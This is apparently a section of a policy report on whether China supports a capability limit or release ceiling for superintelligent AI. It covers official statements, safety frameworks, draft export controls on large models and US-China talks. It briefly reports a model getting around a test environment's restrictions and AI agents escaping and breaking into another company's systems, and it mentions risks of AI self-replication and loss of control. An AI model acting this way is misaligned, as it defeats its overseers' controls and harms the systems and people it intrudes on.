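Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a release ceiling would achieve little without the Chinese government's participation. China's leaders encourage open release and have not agreed to any limit on how capable AI may become. Their warnings that AI must not escape human control can look like support for such a limit, but they have promised only to keep AI under control.

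### Official statements on control

President Xi Jinping gave China's most authoritative statement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He encouraged open source and technology sharing, and said AI must always remain under human control. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that he also urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI, presumably with US export controls in mind.

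Xi insisted on human control, but he named no system that companies must not build and no test they must pass first. A Chinese developer could therefore keep building stronger models and sincerely say that it meant to control them. One could derive a limit from Xi's words, though he did not do so himself, because a government that insists on human control should not let anyone build a superintelligence if nobody knows how to control one.

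The institutions China launched that week are meant to spread AI. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes an action plan China also released to promote its open-source models abroad. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. In October the Ministry of Commerce promised easier technology exports for cooperation among the new organisation's members. It did not mention any restraint members would owe in return, whereas the nuclear bargain requires restraint in exchange for technology.

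Chinese regulators have been more specific than Xi about what could go wrong. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a series of safety frameworks that experts draft under the internet regulator's guidance. The first, in 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

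The third is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published in September 2026. The committee now sees signs that AI is speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether humans will still be able to predict and steer AI. It also wants research into common rules for catastrophic risks. But it describes innovation and development as the first priority, and the framework is guidance from a standards body rather than a ban.

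The committee warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also lists faults of closed models, such as safety rules that outsiders cannot audit. Chinese regulators therefore know that publishing weights is hard to undo, so their later decisions on exports are more informative.

The government reacts differently when American companies raise the same dangers. On 13 September State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Yet China dismissed as "fearmongering" a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI might destroy humanity, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development a Cold War tactic. These reactions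 suggest that Beijing distrusts a slowdown proposed by its competitors. They don't show that it thinks the risk is imaginary, since its own frameworks describe that risk.

### The Party press, scientists and companies

In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on threats to human survival. Its appearance there suggests the Party considers the subject important. But an article in a Party journal doesn't require a ministry to stop a training run or a company to keep its weights private.

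Some of China's best-known scientists support a limit, though they speak for themselves and not for the government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. In July 2026 Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported the speech, so he can evidently make this case publicly in China.

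Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from recent progress, that China needs its own version of Mythos. Zhou doesn't represent the whole industry, but his company is a major supplier to the Chinese government. His argument is common in arms races, where the danger of a rival's system is treated as a reason to build one too.

### What China and the United States have agreed

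During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so despite its name, the dialogue concerns AI in general.

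The countries also agreed on a channel to communicate about AI incidents, although the White House did not specify what counts as an incident. Such a channel could help in a crisis, and governments that have never discussed AI risks are unlikely to agree on inspections. But neither country agreed to limit what it builds. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which rules out most of what a treaty would need.

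Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint AI safety rules, according to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). As he described it, the agreement is to write rules, and it doesn't settle whether they would cap training, restrict releases or do neither. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control.

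In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives the most specific account, describing an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would restrict how AI is used, but not how capable it can be. A country could build a superintelligence, publish its weights and still comply, as long as a person approved each major military operation.

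None of these statements or agreements commits China to a limit on superintelligence. The military agreement comes closest to a binding restraint, but it doesn't cover superintelligence. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says progress is slow because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard to "take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

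### What came of the plan to restrict releases

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai took part. Two of the sources said the proposed limits covered open models as well as closed ones, though perhaps only future models.

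At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed how a limit might work. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Companies would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to offer them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. The top tier would be a release ceiling, but the domestic option would work only if companies kept the weights on their servers, because weights that anyone in China could download would soon spread abroad.

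The government chose something much looser. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), together with the science ministry, published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Public comments closed on 15 November. From the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the ministry before exporting them.

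According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft would restrict a large model if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology and cannot export a prohibited one. In answers to reporters (2026), the commerce ministry explained how the rules would treat different ways of offering a restricted model.

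| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through its servers, an app or a website | Not a technology export |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Other local installation abroad | Export controls apply |
| Publication as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |

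The ministry sensibly distinguishes between letting foreigners use a model and giving them the model itself. But it makes an exception for publishing the weights openly, which is the hardest kind of transfer to reverse. A company could need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, yet get a licence almost at once to publish the same weights for everyone. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. These exceptions make sense for promoting Chinese open source, but they would do little to contain a dangerous model.

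The numerical tests don't amount to a release ceiling either. The computing threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training, and higher than the speculative estimate for GPT-5. The top-ten test could cover a smaller model, but only until enough stronger ones push it out of the top ten, and the ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the list. This fits a policy of protecting a national advantage while it lasts. A release ceiling would keep a model off limits if it could help someone build a forbidden system, however many better models there were.

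The list of prohibited exports is closer to a release ceiling, because one of its bans depends on what a technology can do. That ban covers technology with which AI generates and mutates malicious code. The ministry justifies it by the harm that hostile groups could do with such technology and the need to keep AI under human control. The draft would also forbid the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data". If the malicious-code ban covers general-purpose models that happen to write good malicious code, rather than only tools built for that purpose, many future open releases could be illegal. The ministry's assurance that most AI technology will remain free to export suggests a narrower reading.

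China applied the rules permissively at first. On 22 October, six days after they appeared, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. Officials could hardly have run thorough new safety tests on the companies' models in that time, so the procedure seems closer to giving notice than to passing a review.

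Even so, registration lets officials see a restricted model before the public does, and they could later replace the automatic licence with a real review. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not stopping model releases but is making clear that it can. That seems right for future models, but Beijing can't recall weights that are already published.

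### Whether Chinese companies still publish their best models

Leading Chinese companies were still publishing very strong models in December. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion weights, 50% more than the draft's threshold. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai keep some models closed, as they did before the October rules.

Some flagship Chinese models are late, reportedly because of pressure from the United States. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 were delayed because Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power in overseas data centres, and because OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to distil their models (train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one). If this continues, the gap between open and closed models could widen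 without any release ceiling. But Z.ai could still publish GLM-5.5 once it is ready, because a delay does not limit how capable a released model can be.

### The motives on each side

China has strong commercial reasons to release models openly. Tan points out that foreign users of Chinese models may also buy Chinese chips, cloud services and other infrastructure. In June 2026 the value of China's semiconductor exports was up 122% from a year earlier, and that of its computing equipment exports was up 53%. Free models also give China influence, including in developing countries, because companies and governments that build services on them have a reason to care what Beijing thinks. The new cooperation organisation could also help China shape technical standards in developing countries.

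A slowdown would also probably preserve the current American lead. Chinese open models still trail the closed frontier, and Bessent believes that China is many years behind in chips. A treaty to freeze training and count chips could look to Beijing much like the export controls it already faces. Framework 3.0 lists such controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. American companies, for their part, fear losing that lead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

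The security case against open release is getting stronger as models improve. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may find models with Mythos-like cyber and biological capabilities too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Loss of control is also a practical concern, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

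Security can also be an argument for open models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful. Many of the fears Chinese officials have voiced also concern closed American models. Withholding Chinese weights would not protect China from Mythos, and might leave some defenders with worse tools.

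These motives could lead China to stop publishing its best models without supporting any limit on superintelligence. A government that regards frontier AI as a national asset may keep the strongest weights at home while developing stronger ones. Whatever Beijing's reasons, this would remove one source of help for a covert project elsewhere, but it would not slow China's own work towards superintelligence. China might also lift the restriction as soon as the technology no longer gave it an advantage, even if the technology was still dangerous.

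### The same test for the United States

The United States has not backed a limit either, and its government is more openly hostile to one. Trump's objection to global control of AI applies especially to a superintelligence treaty, which would need international inspectors. American companies showed more interest in restraint in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their development. But these decisions were voluntary, and a company can reverse them when a competitor catches up.

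Americans are also divided on open releases. In July 2026 a group of companies signed a letter supporting open weights. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' reliance on Chinese open models a security risk and recommended building up American open models instead. This might reduce dependence on China, but it would not make a limit easier to enforce, because a covert project can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

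The US government has acted forcefully against closed models. Its June order to Anthropic barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. When Reuters reported on the Chinese talks in July, Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations. An American company that published the weights of a similarly capable model would make them available to everyone the June order was meant to exclude.

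Neither country is therefore promoting open releases that would undermine a limit it is bound by. That would change if the joint rules Trump described became a cap on capability and both governments kept their current release policies. China could then fairly quickly use its registration system to cap the capability of openly released models, by testing models before their weights leave the company and ending the automatic licence for open source.
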